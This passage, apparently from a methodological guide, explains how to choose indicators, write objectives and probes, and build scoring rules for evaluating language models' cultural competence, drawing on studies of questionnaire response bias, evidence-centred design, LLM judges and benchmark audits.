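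Bhatt and Diaz also compared the outputs with the two value surveys, to see whether countries with similar values received similar text. The correlations were weak, slightly positive for Hofstede's scores and mostly slightly negative for the World Values Survey. They conclude that survey-based measures of cultural competence do not correlate with measures taken from models in use. The comparison does not support a conclusion that broad, because the survey data came from people and so cannot show whether a model's own survey answers predict what it writes. The similarity measure also counts shared words, so text for two countries with identical values can score as less similar because the names of people and parliaments differ.

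Conversational tasks come closest to what users do, but a single score for a whole transcript, as in Tan and colleagues' *CultureConverse*, does not isolate adaptation. The added realism makes scores harder to explain, so an evaluator has good reason to keep a few narrow indicators as well.

### Whether questionnaire answers are good evidence

The easiest way to find out about a model's character or skills is to ask it. Researchers have given models questionnaires on personality, values, morality and attitudes to risk, and have often interpreted the scores as they would a person's.

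The method has a poor record even with people, at least for cultural competence. In *Theoretical and Practical Advances in the Assessment of Cross-Cultural Competence* (2012), Gabrenya, Griffith and colleagues reviewed 34 instruments recommended in the civilian and military literature. Their summary describes the instruments' construct validity as poor, but their counts cover only whether scores were related to how well people performed or adjusted abroad. The evidence for this was good for five instruments, moderate for two, and either poor or missing for 25, which the review does not break down further. The other two instruments were not quantitative.

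Nearly all the instruments relied on self-report, and few measured behaviour. People who want a posting abroad have a reason to exaggerate their skill, and others may still misjudge their own. Gabrenya and colleagues criticize scales including the Cultural Intelligence Scale, which belongs to the same tradition as Earley and Ang's theory. They suspect that it measures self-confidence more than competence.

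With language models there is a further problem, which Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, set out to measure. To do so, they compared items that personality questionnaires word in opposite directions. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse one. Meyer and colleagues treat each answer as a mixture of the trait and a response bias, meaning a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Apart from noise,

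average answer to forward items = trait + bias

average answer to reverse items = (2 × midpoint − trait) + bias.

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. A fairly neurotic person with a trait level of 4 and no bias answers 4 to forward items and 2 to reverse ones. A model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 answers 4 to both. On a questionnaire with only forward items, the two would get the same score.

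The same equations can be used to test a whole group. The correlation between each member's forward and reverse averages will be negative if the members differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Meyer and colleagues ran this test on five personality scales with 56 models and 20,993 people. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Under their equations, the share of the differences that comes from bias is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2. For neuroticism, where the correlations were −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, bias accounts for 9 percent of the differences among people and 84 percent among models.

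Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item, but excluding them did not turn any correlation negative. The finding means that ranking models by their scores on such a scale mostly ranks them by how they use the scale. It concerns differences between models, so it does not prove that every answer from a particular model is bias.

Meyer and colleagues then widened the comparison to 29 instruments by adding 24 measures of attitudes to risk, some of them behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. They measured how closely the items in each instrument agreed. Test designers usually summarize this agreement with Cronbach's alpha, and they normally take a value near 1 as a sign of a good scale. In models, alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse items, but on balanced instruments agreement fell to about zero and alpha turned negative. Across the 29 instruments,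 the correlation between the share of reverse items and the average agreement was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

The behavioural tasks did no better than the questionnaires, which matters for anyone who hopes to avoid the problems of self-report by putting a model in a scenario. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that tends to choose B will appear risk-seeking. In GYROval, Didenko and colleagues could identify which option counted towards the score in 141 items, and it was the second option in 129 of them. They kept the order fixed in the main run after finding no substantial effect of order in a pilot, but they no longer have the details of that pilot. A model with a slight preference for second options would therefore appear to hold a particular set of values.

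More capable models show less of this bias. On Meyer and colleagues' overall measure, open-weight models averaged 0.48 and ten proprietary models averaged 0.23, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. The researchers tested the proprietary models in April and May 2026, and newer models may show even less bias.

Balancing the items helps but doesn't remove every distortion. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that GPT-4's shift towards socially desirable answers fell from 0.81 to 0.38 points when every item was reverse-coded, so about half of the effect remained. This is roughly consistent with Meyer and colleagues' equations, in which a wish to look agreeable appears as more of the trait and not as bias.

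Questionnaires might work if they asked about things models do, instead of parties and worries as these human questionnaires do. Contreras (2026) tried this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, writing 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each item was given to 25 models 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests from the same models. Three language models judged all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

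Human raters and the judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. The ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations of 0.55 or more, so unreliability cannot explain the low figure. The mismatch was clearest for guardedness, where raters saw stable differences between models but the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of −0.14 with those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

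Wordiness was a partial exception, at 0.40, but even there the self-descriptions hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. With 25 models, the estimates for single traits are rough, and the one for wordiness is compatible with no relationship. A shared response bias could also have produced the high alphas, because Contreras kept the 100 of 240 items that grouped together best and set each item's scoring direction by the sign of its correlation with its group.

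In the study, the models' self-descriptions on a trait that roughly amounts to being a responsive assistant correlated at 0.53 with ratings from language-model judges but only 0.18 with ratings from people. An evaluator who checked the questionnaire against the judges alone would have thought it worked, and the same mistake is possible with any kind of indicator.

Didenko and colleagues summarize three studies of values with similar results. Shen and colleagues compared the weight a model gave to a value with its ratings of matching actions, and found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between a model's stated values and its choices in a donation task. In the third study, STONIC, the median correlation between a values questionnaire and free-text responses to situations was 0.04 across 14 models. Shen and colleagues' test is the least direct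 because rating an action is another form of self-report.

None of these studies compares a model's rating of its own cultural competence with its tested competence. The evidence against self-report comes from personality, caution and values. Since self-report failed there with both human and purpose-built questionnaires, an evaluator should assume that it is a poor indicator of any part of cultural competence until someone shows otherwise. It is still a reasonable indicator of how a model describes itself to users, which matters when someone asks whether to trust it with a wedding speech.

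### When indicators should agree

Meyer and colleagues' results show that a high alpha can mislead. A low alpha can mislead too, because whether indicators of the same construct should agree depends on how they relate to it. Streiner (2003), in *Being Inconsistent About Consistency*, explains this with Bollen and Lennox's (1991) distinction between reflective indicators, which are effects of the construct, and formative indicators, which define it.

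Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, give melancholia as a reflective example. Melancholia makes people tired, low in mood and unable to sleep, so someone with one of these symptoms will tend to have the others. Each indicator is the construct multiplied by some coefficient, plus error:

indicator = coefficient × construct + error.

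Life stress works the other way round. Losing a job, getting divorced and losing a relative all add to a person's stress, but a divorce does not make a death in the family more likely. Here the construct is a weighted sum of its indicators, plus whatever the list leaves out:

construct = (weight₁ × indicator₁) + (weight₂ × indicator₂) + … + remainder.

The Apgar score is a well-known clinical example of the formative pattern. Shortly after a birth, a doctor or midwife gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points for each of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up. Fava, Sonino and Guidi (2025), in *Measuring clinical findings*, describe it as a pioneer among clinical indexes. They say the components of such indexes do not need to resemble one another. Each component does need to add information. The five signs may correlate, since a baby short of oxygen tends to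 do badly on several, but the score would be just as useful if they didn't.

Alpha makes the difference concrete. The standardized version depends only on the number of indicators, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*, as Cortina (1993) explains:

α = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

With three indicators and an average correlation of 0.6, alpha is 1.8 ÷ 2.2, or 0.82. With an average correlation of 0.1, it is 0.3 ÷ 1.2, or 0.25. An alpha of 0.25 is a problem for a reflective set, because three effects of one cause should be more closely related, but it is unremarkable for a formative set. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*, a guide for health researchers, reports agreement among experts that alpha is interpretable only for reflective sets whose items all measure the same construct. Even for those sets, alpha can be high when the correlations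 are weak if there are many indicators. For example, 30 indicators with an average correlation of 0.1 give an alpha of 0.77.

Suppose an evaluator measures sensing with three indicators of whether a model notices that culture matters, one each for questions about greetings, gifts and meals. If one general habit of noticing lies behind all three, the set is reflective, and dropping the gifts indicator does limited harm. If every pair of indicators has a correlation of 0.6, alpha falls from 0.82 to 0.75, and the score still measures the same habit, a little less precisely.

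Representational richness is different because its parts, global diversity, intra-cultural variance and stereotype avoidance, need not rise together. A model might list musicians from every continent and still describe all Indians as eating the same breakfast. If a model scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on the three parts, its average is 0.6. An evaluator might notice that stereotype avoidance hardly correlates with the other two and drop it to make the scale more consistent. The model's score would then rise to 0.85 without any improvement in the model, and it would no longer measure stereotype avoidance. Dropping the breathing item from the Apgar score would have a similar effect. In an artificial case, a baby with zero for breathing and full marks for everything else would go from 8 points out of 10 to 8 out of 8.

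Many tests of cultural competence will combine the two. The questions that feed a single indicator can be reflective, while the indicators that make up a part are formative. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, argue that even this is too simple, and add a separate category for variables that affect a construct without measuring it. Fluency in Thai is a plausible example. It probably helps a model serve Thai users, but adding a grammar score to a measure of cultural competence would change what it measures.

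An evaluator can misuse the word "formative" to excuse any set of indicators that fail to agree. Writing down whether each set is formative, and why, before looking at the correlations can prevent this. The evidence will often be too weak to settle the question afterwards. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5.

Some methodologists would abandon formative measurement entirely. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates*, a draft paper in the philosophy of science, sets out their objections and answers them. One objection is that a sum of unlike things is not a coherent quantity. Total cholesterol, for example, combines two types that affect heart disease differently, so a change in the total has no clear meaning without knowing which type changed. Another is that when researchers choose weights to predict an outcome,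 the composite changes with the outcome, so a measure of socioeconomic status built to predict life expectancy may differ from one built to predict happiness.

The draft replies that such a composite should change with its purpose, as long as its users state that purpose. This seems right for cultural competence, where the total ought to be calculated differently for a travel assistant than for a school chatbot. The cholesterol objection still applies to any total reported without its components, and choosing the weights is a problem for when the evaluator combines the scores.

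### A procedure for choosing

These points suggest a procedure to apply to one part at a time. The evaluator lists candidate indicators, writes down why each would be evidence about the part, and then names a rival explanation for a good score. For example, suppose an assistant drafts workplace messages in Japanese and the part is pragmatic proficiency.

| Candidate | Why it might be evidence | Rival explanation for a high score | Decision |
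|---|---|---|---|
| The model agrees that it adapts its tone to the reader | A model that adjusts its tone might describe itself accurately | It agrees with most statements, or with flattering ones | Drop |
| It picks the politest of four phrases | It cannot use a polite form that it doesn't know | It picks the longest or most formal-looking option | Move to epistemic fidelity |
| Its formal drafts contain honorific forms | Formal Japanese business messages need them | It puts honorifics into every message | Keep only if casual messages count against overuse |
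| Japanese office workers find the draft suitable | They are the people who would receive it | They reward length or polish | Keep, and compare drafts of similar length |
| The draft changes when the reader is a close friend and not a senior colleague | The register should follow the relationship | The word "friend" triggers casual language everywhere | Keep, and include friends to whom one would still write formally at work |

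The column of rival explanations matters most. Few candidate indicators have no plausible rival explanation, so an evaluator who cannot think of one should ask somebody from the culture concerned. It is often better to add a contrasting case, as with the casual messages, than to discard the indicator. Self-report is the exception in this list, because balancing the statements would correct for automatic agreement but not for flattery, and Contreras's results give little reason to expect that the corrected self-reports would match the drafts.

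The evaluator should then check the column for repeated rivals, because indicators that share a rival are weaker together than they seem. If a language-model judge replaced the office workers and was also used for the comparison of friends and colleagues, its biases could affect both indicators. In Contreras's study, the language-model judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If both indicators rewarded length, they could agree for that reason alone, and the agreement could be mistaken for confirmation.

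The remaining indicators have to cover the part. For a reflective set, the evaluator can choose the clearest few and drop the rest, but a formative set needs at least one indicator for every aspect in the definition, even if it correlates poorly with the others. The three indicators left in the table mostly concern register, and Dev and colleagues define pragmatic proficiency to also include content, such as whether an apology should explain how the mistake happened. The evaluator therefore needs a fourth indicator for content. If there is no money for one, the evaluator should report the result as a score for register in Japanese workplace messages, not for pragmatic proficiency.

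## Writing an objective, a probe and a scoring rule for each indicator

Two evaluators who both choose factual accuracy as an indicator can get very different results, depending on how they test it. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 59 questions about the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, in two formats. Given four options, GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, chose the correct one 87.0 percent of the time. When it had to explain the answer in two to four sentences, an Igbo linguist rated 2.3 percent of its explanations fully accurate and gave about 96 percent a zero. The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 97.2 to 26.0 percent.

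One person did all the rating, so strict marking may account for some of the difference. Even so, both tests could carry the label "factual accuracy", and a reader who saw only that label would not know which result to expect, which facts the test covers or which mistakes it should catch. Uzor and colleagues did specify the mistakes in their multiple-choice version. Each wrong option represents one misunderstanding, such as a Western assumption, a custom of the neighbouring Yoruba or Hausa, or a stereotype about Africa in general, so a wrong choice suggests which misunderstanding led to it.

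### The form of an objective

An evaluation objective needs four things:

- **Behaviour:** what the model does, described so that someone could find it in a transcript.
- **Conditions:** the language, the format, and the information and tools available to the model.
- **Contrast:** the failure, or the easier route to a good answer, that the test has to rule out.
- **Claim:** what the evaluator may conclude from a pass.

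Dev and colleagues' objective for factual accuracy is to test whether a model recalls traditions correctly without confusing them with those of neighbouring cultures. Their probe asks about a New Year's Eve tradition in Indonesia. The objective includes a behaviour and a contrast, but not the test conditions or the limits of what a pass would show. A fuller version might read: "Asked in English, without answer options or web search, the model describes a New Year's Eve custom that Indonesians practise, and does not attribute a neighbouring country's custom to them. A pass shows that it can recall this custom under these conditions." This wording makes it clear that one question is not enough to show that the model knows Indonesian traditions.

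The form borrows from educational testing. Shute, in *The Essence of ECD*, notes that every assessment depends on an inference from what people do under particular conditions to an attribute that nobody can see, such as creativity. For language models, the difference between the behavior and the attribute deserves its own line in the form, because models can often reach a right answer by a route that a human examinee would not take.

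### Evidence-centred design

Shute writes about evidence-centred design, which Robert Mislevy, Russell Almond and Linda Steinberg developed in the late 1990s at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. It has three main components. The competency model lists what the test should measure. The evidence model specifies which behaviours would reveal it and how to score them. The task model describes the situations that should produce those behaviours.

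Shute illustrates them with tennis. The competency model contains strokes, serve and footwork, with the most weight on footwork because a good stroke depends on it. The task is to play on a court, since an essay about tennis would produce the wrong evidence. In the evidence model, a scorer gives a player's forehand up to two points on each of three indicators. A player who gets one point on each scores 3 out of 6, or 0.5, which is medium under Shute's cut-offs. A statistical model then uses that result to update the estimate of the player's overall skill.

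The objective should also state the test conditions, including the language and format of the questions, because these can distort an estimate of a model's ability. Court surface has a similar effect in tennis. Rafael Nadal won far more on clay than on grass, so a test on grass alone would underestimate his general ability and a test on clay alone might overestimate it.

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) emphasizes that designers specify every component of the argument before writing items or collecting data. In *ECBD*, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) adapted evidence-centered design to language benchmarks. They begin with the benchmark's intended use and then divide the design into five modules. For each module, the designer describes the choice, justifies it, and supports the justification with evidence. A worksheet turns these steps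 into 20 questions.

Liu and colleagues tried the worksheet on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions from real users, and on SuperGLUE and HELM, two larger benchmark collections that reuse BoolQ.

| Module | What the designer decides | What Liu and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What to measure, and why that suits the intended use | SuperGLUE treats causal reasoning as part of language understanding without defining it or explaining the connection |
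| Content | Which items could produce evidence | HELM uses BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, without justifying the choice |
| Adaptation | How to instruct or prepare the models | Only HELM sets a method, which is to put five worked examples in the prompt |
| Assembly | Which of the available items to use, and how many | HELM takes up to 1,000 items from each dataset but does not explain exactly how it selects them |
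| Evidence | How to turn responses into values and combine them | Where the designers justify a metric, they mostly call it standard or cite earlier practice |

Using the evidence module, Liu and colleagues also found an unexplained assumption in a new metric, HELM's measure of bias in representation. The metric counts words associated with different groups, such as the surname "Gomez" for Hispanic people, and compares the counts with an equal split. They found that HELM describes the word lists well but doesn't explain why an equal split should represent the absence of bias. A story set in Mexico, for example, would score badly if most of its characters had Hispanic surnames.

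Three benchmarks are too few to show how common these gaps are, and Liu and colleagues relied on the papers that introduced them, not on websites or code. The reuse of BoolQ is still a useful warning, because reusing questions is the easiest way to build a test. Draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, puts defining objectives and selecting benchmarks together in the first stage, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). An evaluator who selects the benchmark first will be tempted to write an objective that fits it.

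### Four objectives and their probes

Dev and colleagues give an objective and an example probe for each of their eleven indicators. Four of these pairs show how easily a sensible probe can fail to match a sensible objective.

For salience detection, the model should distinguish questions that need social or cultural reasoning from those that rest on universal facts. The two probes are questions about how to address a professor and how to calculate the area of a circle. If the model answers "Use 'Professor' and their surname" to the first and gives the formula for the second, both answers are reasonable, but they don't show whether it made the distinction, because a model that treated forms of address as universal facts would have given the same answers. Asking the model to label the questions would test only whether it can make the distinction when prompted.

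A better test adds a detail such as "I'm a student in Seoul" to both questions, then repeats them with "Amsterdam" in place of "Seoul". The advice about the professor should take the city into account, but the formula should stay the same. A pass is good evidence of sensing. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have detected that culture mattered but lacked information about the local custom. A model can also tell the original two questions apart just by checking for mathematics. Dev and colleagues have a harder question elsewhere in their paper, about whether chips are usually served hot or cold. Its wording doesn't signal that culture matters, but the answer depends on it because Americans and Britons use "chips" for different foods.

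The Manhattan question, which probes contextual disambiguation, needs to be paired with one about a district where passengers do not tip, to catch models that give American advice everywhere. A wrong answer to the second question could mean that the model missed the clue or that it lacks knowledge of the custom. To find out which, the evaluator can ask again and name the city. If the model is right about "Tokyo" but wrong about "Shinjuku", one of Tokyo's districts, it has the knowledge but failed to connect the clue to it.

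Specific artifact retrieval has a different problem. The objective is to test whether the model names real, local places in Brazil, such as Lençóis Maranhenses, instead of inventing places or relying on tourist traps. The probe is a request for "unique places to visit". But Dev and colleagues' description of a good answer to nearly the same question includes Christ the Redeemer, perhaps the most famous tourist site in the country, alongside Lençóis Maranhenses and Jalapão.

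There is no contradiction if the objective means that a model should not rely *only* on famous sites, but a scorer has to know that. Their own answer shows how much depends on the rule:

| Rule | Value for Christ the Redeemer, Lençóis Maranhenses and Jalapão |
|---|---|
| Zero for any list that includes a famous site | 0 |
| The share of places that are real and lesser known | 0.67 |
| One point for at least two real, lesser-known places and no invented ones | 1 |

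The third rule fits the objective best, because a visitor to Brazil may reasonably want to hear about the statue as well. It needs a list of famous sites, which the evaluator should draw up before seeing any answers. The probe should also ask for a fixed number of places, because otherwise a model that lists twenty will have more chances both to include two good ones and to invent one.

The norm adherence probe, about a guest called Chris who left food on his plate in Brazil, is meant to test whether the model can apply local norms to a situation. But a model that always answers yes has an even chance of being right. Dev and colleagues note that leaving food can signal abundance in China and waste in Japan, so asking about all three countries would show whether the model's verdict depends on the country. The scorer should also check the reason, since "yes, because Brazilians dislike large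 meals" might give the right verdict by luck.

Even with these changes, the question tests whether a model can judge someone else's manners. The name "norm adherence" suggests that the model itself follows local norms when writing for a user, which the probe does not test. The evaluator can rename the indicator "norm judgement" or write a different kind of probe.

### Diagnostic and naturalistic probes

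Dev and colleagues call the question about Chris's manners a test of pragmatic proficiency, but it resembles what they describe as a diagnostic probe, which isolates a specific piece of knowledge. Their example is a question about kinship terms in a South Asian setting, written so that a model cannot rely on general Western terms. A naturalistic probe instead creates a situation in which a capable assistant would use its knowledge without being asked. To test politeness, the evaluator would set up a social tension that local etiquette would resolve, without asking for a polite reply.

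For the dinner party, a naturalistic probe might be: "I couldn't finish the meal my colleague's mother cooked for us in São Paulo last night. Can you help me write her a thank-you message?" The model has to decide whether to mention the unfinished food. If it writes a long apology, it may have the norm wrong, or it may have assumed that the user wanted to apologize.

A naturalistic probe can have a knowledge-based indicator, although Dev and colleagues pair naturalistic probes with perception-based indicators and diagnostic probes with knowledge-based ones. For example, a traveller might really ask the Manhattan question, and a scorer can check the answer against a published figure. The choice of probe should depend on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. A developer who wants to know why a model fails needs diagnostic probes, while someone deciding whether to release the model in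 Brazil needs naturalistic ones to see how it handles ordinary requests.

To estimate how often users will encounter a failure, the evaluator has to draw the prompts from actual use, or at least match the mix of topics that users bring, not just word the prompts realistically. A hundred invented thank-you messages can show that a failure happens, but if 30 percent of them produce it, the evaluator still knows little about how often it happens on a typical day.

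The two kinds are most informative when they test the same norm. A model that answers the question about Chris correctly but then writes an unsuitable message probably has trouble applying the norm. If it fails both, the evaluator should first suspect a gap in its knowledge.

### Scoring rules

The simplest rule is an exact match with a stored answer. It suits multiple-choice questions and other short, fixed responses, but it would reject "about a fifth of the fare" if the stored answer were "20 percent". Exact matching also needs a policy for missing answers. In Uzor and colleagues' study, a limit on output length cut off GPT-OSS 20B, a model that reasons before it replies, and 60.5 percent of its multiple-choice responses came back empty. Uzor and colleagues scored these as wrong, but when the model did answer, with the options in their original order, it was right 97.0 percent of the time.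 They therefore draw no conclusions about its cultural competence. A separate code for "no answer" would have distinguished missing answers from wrong ones.

A looser rule compares the meaning of a response with a reference answer. Automatic similarity measures are a poor choice for this, as Dev and colleagues point out, because an email can match a reference almost word for word and still contain the wrong honorific. Many evaluators now use a language model for this comparison. *Common to Whom?* (2026), a test with 515 questions about everyday customs in India, uses Google's Gemini Flash 3.0 to classify answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The judge accepts paraphrases and equivalent terms, such as "clay stove" for *chulha*, but an answer counts as correct only if every detail in it also appears in the reference. This prevents a model from getting full marks by listing many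 customs that happen to include the right one. It also denies full marks to an answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, which is a serious problem if the indicator is intra-cultural variance.

Rubrics let a scorer credit different good answers. The linguist in the Igbo study used the same general rubric for every question. For epistemic fidelity, an answer scored 2 if it was completely accurate and culturally specific, 1 if it was partially accurate or surface-level, and 0 if it was wrong, fabricated or blank. Representational richness had a similar scale, from no meaningful cultural content to rich and nuanced content.

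The linguist gave all 1,415 responses the same score for accuracy as for richness. Uzor and colleagues argue that this reflects the nature of cultural knowledge, because detail built on a false premise is not real depth. That explains why inaccurate answers can't score well for richness, but not why no accurate answer lost a richness point for being brief. The questions may be too narrow to allow much variety, or the linguist may have treated the two scales as one. Uzor and colleagues suggest testing the relationship with responses that are accurate but sparse, or elaborate but wrong. An evaluator can write a few of these in an afternoon, and should score them before running any model and reword the rubric if the two scores still match.

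### Rubrics for individual questions

The alternative is to write criteria for each question, as in OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025). IndQA has 2,278 questions on ten areas of Indian culture, in 12 languages including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI recruited 261 experts, among them journalists, scholars and a chess grandmaster, to write and review them. Each question comes with an ideal answer and a list of things a response should include or avoid. The experts gave every criterion a number of points according to its importance. A language model decides which criteria the response meets, and the score is

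score = points for criteria met ÷ total points available.

Specific criteria leave the grader much less to interpret than "rich and nuanced". But when their points are added together, an answer's other strengths can make up for a central mistake. Suppose a rubric for the question about Christian weddings in Kerala gives 4 points for naming the *minnukettu* ceremony and 2 each for describing the clothing, leaving out Western ceremonies and writing clearly. A clear answer that describes the clothing correctly and includes no Western ceremonies, but doesn't name the *minnukettu*, earns 6 out of 10. A clear answer that names the *minnukettu*, but ignores the clothing and adds a Western ceremony, also earns 6. If the objective is to test whether the model knows the central ritual, these two answers should not receive the same score.

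OpenAI's choice of questions also limits what the scores mean. OpenAI tested the draft questions on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for later models to improve, but a low score does not show how a model handles typical questions about India. Suppose experts drafted 100 questions and the filter kept 20. A model that could answer the other 80 and half of the 20 would score 50 percent on the test, though it could answer 90 percent of the drafts.

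OpenAI acknowledges that the filter could disadvantage its own models against competitors'. It also acknowledges that the questions differ between languages, so a higher score in Tamil than in Odia does not mean that a model is better at Tamil. It recommends using IndQA to track progress within a family of models. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that its models have improved considerably, but not how often the automated grader agrees with the experts. This matters because automated graders can be lenient about facts. In the Igbo study, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave other models' answers an average of 0.574 out of 2 for epistemic fidelity, while the linguist gave them 0.054.

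### Splitting a judgement into clauses

When a model is the judge, the wording of its instructions is part of the scoring rule. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, reviews research in which models label moral themes in text. In one case, a model found the theme of authority 96 percent more often than human coders did. With worked examples added to the prompt, it found the theme 38 percent less often than the coders did in the same texts.

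Pita replaces one broad judgement with several yes-or-no questions, called clauses. The judge must support each answer with a quotation from the text, and a written rule combines the answers. A good set includes detection clauses, which identify what belongs to the concept, and distinction clauses, which identify what is similar but does not belong. Some concepts also need appraisal clauses, which check that the writer takes a position on the subject rather than just mentioning it.

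Pita (2026), in *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments*, tested the method with AMALIA, a publicly funded Portuguese model with nine billion parameters. The study used AMALIA as a scorer. Its task was to decide whether each of 748 Reddit posts, translated into European Portuguese, expressed the moral theme of authority. Four clauses determine the result:

- **D:** the post refers to an authority or to the social order.
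- **A₁:** it takes a stance on obedience, deference or order.
- **A₂:** it judges the conduct, fitness or legitimacy of someone in power.
- **A₃:** it takes a stance on hierarchy, tradition or order as values.

The rule is

authority = (D and (A₁ or A₂)) or A₃.

A post that mentions a president while complaining about something else meets only D, so it does not count. A post that calls a judge unfit for office meets both D and A₂, so it counts. Three more clauses check for the related themes of equality, proportionality and loyalty, but only to help explain errors.

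Pita then compared this procedure with a single prompt that contained the whole definition and asked for one answer. The F1 scores below measure agreement with human coders. An F1 score falls when a scorer misses cases or wrongly flags others, and a perfect score is 1.

| Scorer | Language of instructions | Single prompt | Clauses and rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA | Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
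| AMALIA | English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

With the single prompt, AMALIA agreed with people almost as well as models eight to thirteen times its size. With the clauses, its agreement fell by half or more. Pita concludes that the theory of authority accounts for only about half of AMALIA's performance under Portuguese instructions, and that the rest probably comes from surface cues, such as outrage in a post that happens to mention somebody powerful.

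The difference may also have arisen because AMALIA was bad at answering the clauses. On the 448 posts reserved for the main test, it answered yes to D, the easiest clause, for 17.9 percent under Portuguese instructions, although about half the posts in the corpus were candidates for the authority label. Such a low rate would ruin the combined score however the model reached its answers to the single prompt. Pita accepts that the clauses are too fine for a model this small, and that even a difference of zero would not prove that the model uses them when answering the single prompt. The comparison is therefore better for finding scorers that cannot apply a rule than for showing how scorers reach a judgement without one.

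Dividing a scoring rule into clauses helps evaluators mainly by letting people see where they disagree. It also lets the rule make an element essential. In the Kerala example, requiring that a response "names the *minnukettu* and does not describe a Western ceremony as Keralan" prevents good prose from making up for a missing ritual. The method is cheap, at about 30 euros for the whole Portuguese study, but someone should first check the judge's answers to each clause against hand-scored responses.

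### A complete specification

The Manhattan question can now become a full test of contextual disambiguation.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model recommends the taxi-tipping custom of the city to which a named district belongs |
| Conditions | English; each question in a new conversation; no web search, user profile or worked examples |
| Contrast | The model gives the same advice everywhere, or does not know the custom |
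| Claim after a pass | Under these conditions, the model can use a district's name to choose between New York's custom and Tokyo's |
| Probes | "How should I tip the driver after my cab ride in Manhattan?" and the same question with "Shinjuku" |
| Controls | The same question with "New York City" and with "Tokyo" |
| Reference | New York: 15–20 percent of the total fare. Tokyo: no tip expected |
| Clauses | R: the answer makes a recommendation for this ride. M: the recommendation matches the reference |
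| Rule | If R and M hold for both controls, the pair passes when they also hold for both districts. If a control fails, record "custom not known". If an answer is empty, repeat the question once, then record "no answer" |

The evaluator also has to define what counts as a match. For New York, a single figure within the range, such as 20 percent, counts, but a fixed sum such as five dollars does not, because the question gives no fare. "It depends on where you are" fails R because the user has already said where they are.

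Suppose that three models have passed both controls and then answer the district questions as follows.

| Result | Answer about Manhattan | Answer about Shinjuku |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | "Tip 15 to 20 percent of the fare, in cash or in the app." | "There's no need to tip. Just pay the fare on the meter." |
| Fail | "Tip 15 to 20 percent of the fare." | "15 to 20 percent is standard for good service." |
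| Disputed | "About 20 percent is normal." | "Tips aren't expected, but round up the fare as a thank-you." |

A model that guessed whether to tip would pass one pair in four, so the evaluator needs more pairs of cities before claiming much. The same model would pass five pairs in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

The third pair of answers is difficult because the advice about Shinjuku begins by agreeing with the reference and then recommends paying extra. One Tokyo resident might consider rounding up an ordinary courtesy, while another might see it as a weaker form of an American habit. The objective settles part of this dispute because its contrast is a model that gives the same advice everywhere, and this model clearly changed its advice with the district. The advice may still be wrong for Tokyo, but that is a question of factual accuracy.

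The rule still has to produce a result. The evaluator can show the answer to several Tokyo residents, without naming the model, and add their decision to the definition of a match. The evaluator then needs to rescore any similar answers. If the residents remain divided, the evaluator should report the model's score twice, once with the disputed pair counted as a pass and once with it counted as a failure.

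## Finding items that test more than one thing

Without its control questions, the Shinjuku test would give the same score to a model that missed the clue and one that didn't know Tokyo's custom. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) audit NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of everyday manners, and show how misleading such scores can be.

### One answer for two decisions

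NormAd-ETI has 2,615 short stories about etiquette from 75 countries. The model reads what a character did and judges whether it was acceptable by answering "yes", "no" or "neither". The correct answer is "yes" for 943 stories, "no" for 875 and "neither", or "neutral", for 797. To test how well models cope with less information, the benchmark provides three levels of context for each story: a specific rule, a general value with a country's name, or the country's name alone.

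The creators made neutral items by pairing a story with a rule from a different group of cultures. In one item, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes. The correct answer is "neither" because the rule has nothing to do with what Maria did.

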